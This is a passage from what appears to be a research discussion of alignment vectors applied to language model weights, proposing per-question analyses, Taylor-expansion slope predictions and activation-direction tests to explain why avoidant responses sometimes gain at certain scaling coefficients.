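The most obvious gap is the lack of results for individual inputs. Shahriar, Liang and Sun and their respective colleagues report shares or average scores, and an average can rise while many inputs move the wrong way. Some inputs did move the wrong way in Shahriar and colleagues' medical test. Avoidant responses won 5% of the questions at λ = 0.5, and on those questions the avoidant response must have gained on the response that had been winning.

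To measure this properly, one could count the questions on which the expert response's lead over the avoidant one shrinks between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, then repeat the comparison with λ = 1, the fully trained model, in place of 0.5. If the lead for a question also shrinks at λ = 1, the training is at fault, but if it shrinks only at λ = 0.5, the problem is the scaling of the vector.

Researchers who edit weights also rarely predict an effect before producing it. They usually try many coefficients and keep the best. The slope in the Taylor expansion, ∇f·τ, depends only on the base model and the vector, so they could calculate it for every question before editing anything. It should predict which questions show the largest changes in output at small coefficients. Comparing those predictions with the actual changes at a coefficient of −1.2 would show how much of the reversal in medicine comes from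 the slope. If the predictions failed there, curvature or general damage to the model would be a more likely explanation.

Finally, researchers could look for a preference in the activations that an alignment vector changes, since they can't read one directly from the vector. They could run the base model and the trained model on the same responses and average the differences in their activations. If the base model's activations along that average direction predicted which response it ranks higher, and adding the direction to its activations reproduced the effect of the weight edit, that would be some evidence that the alignment vector works through an internal measure of preference. A weight edit changes activations differently for different inputs, so the average might miss much of its effect, which would make a failure harder to interpret than a success.
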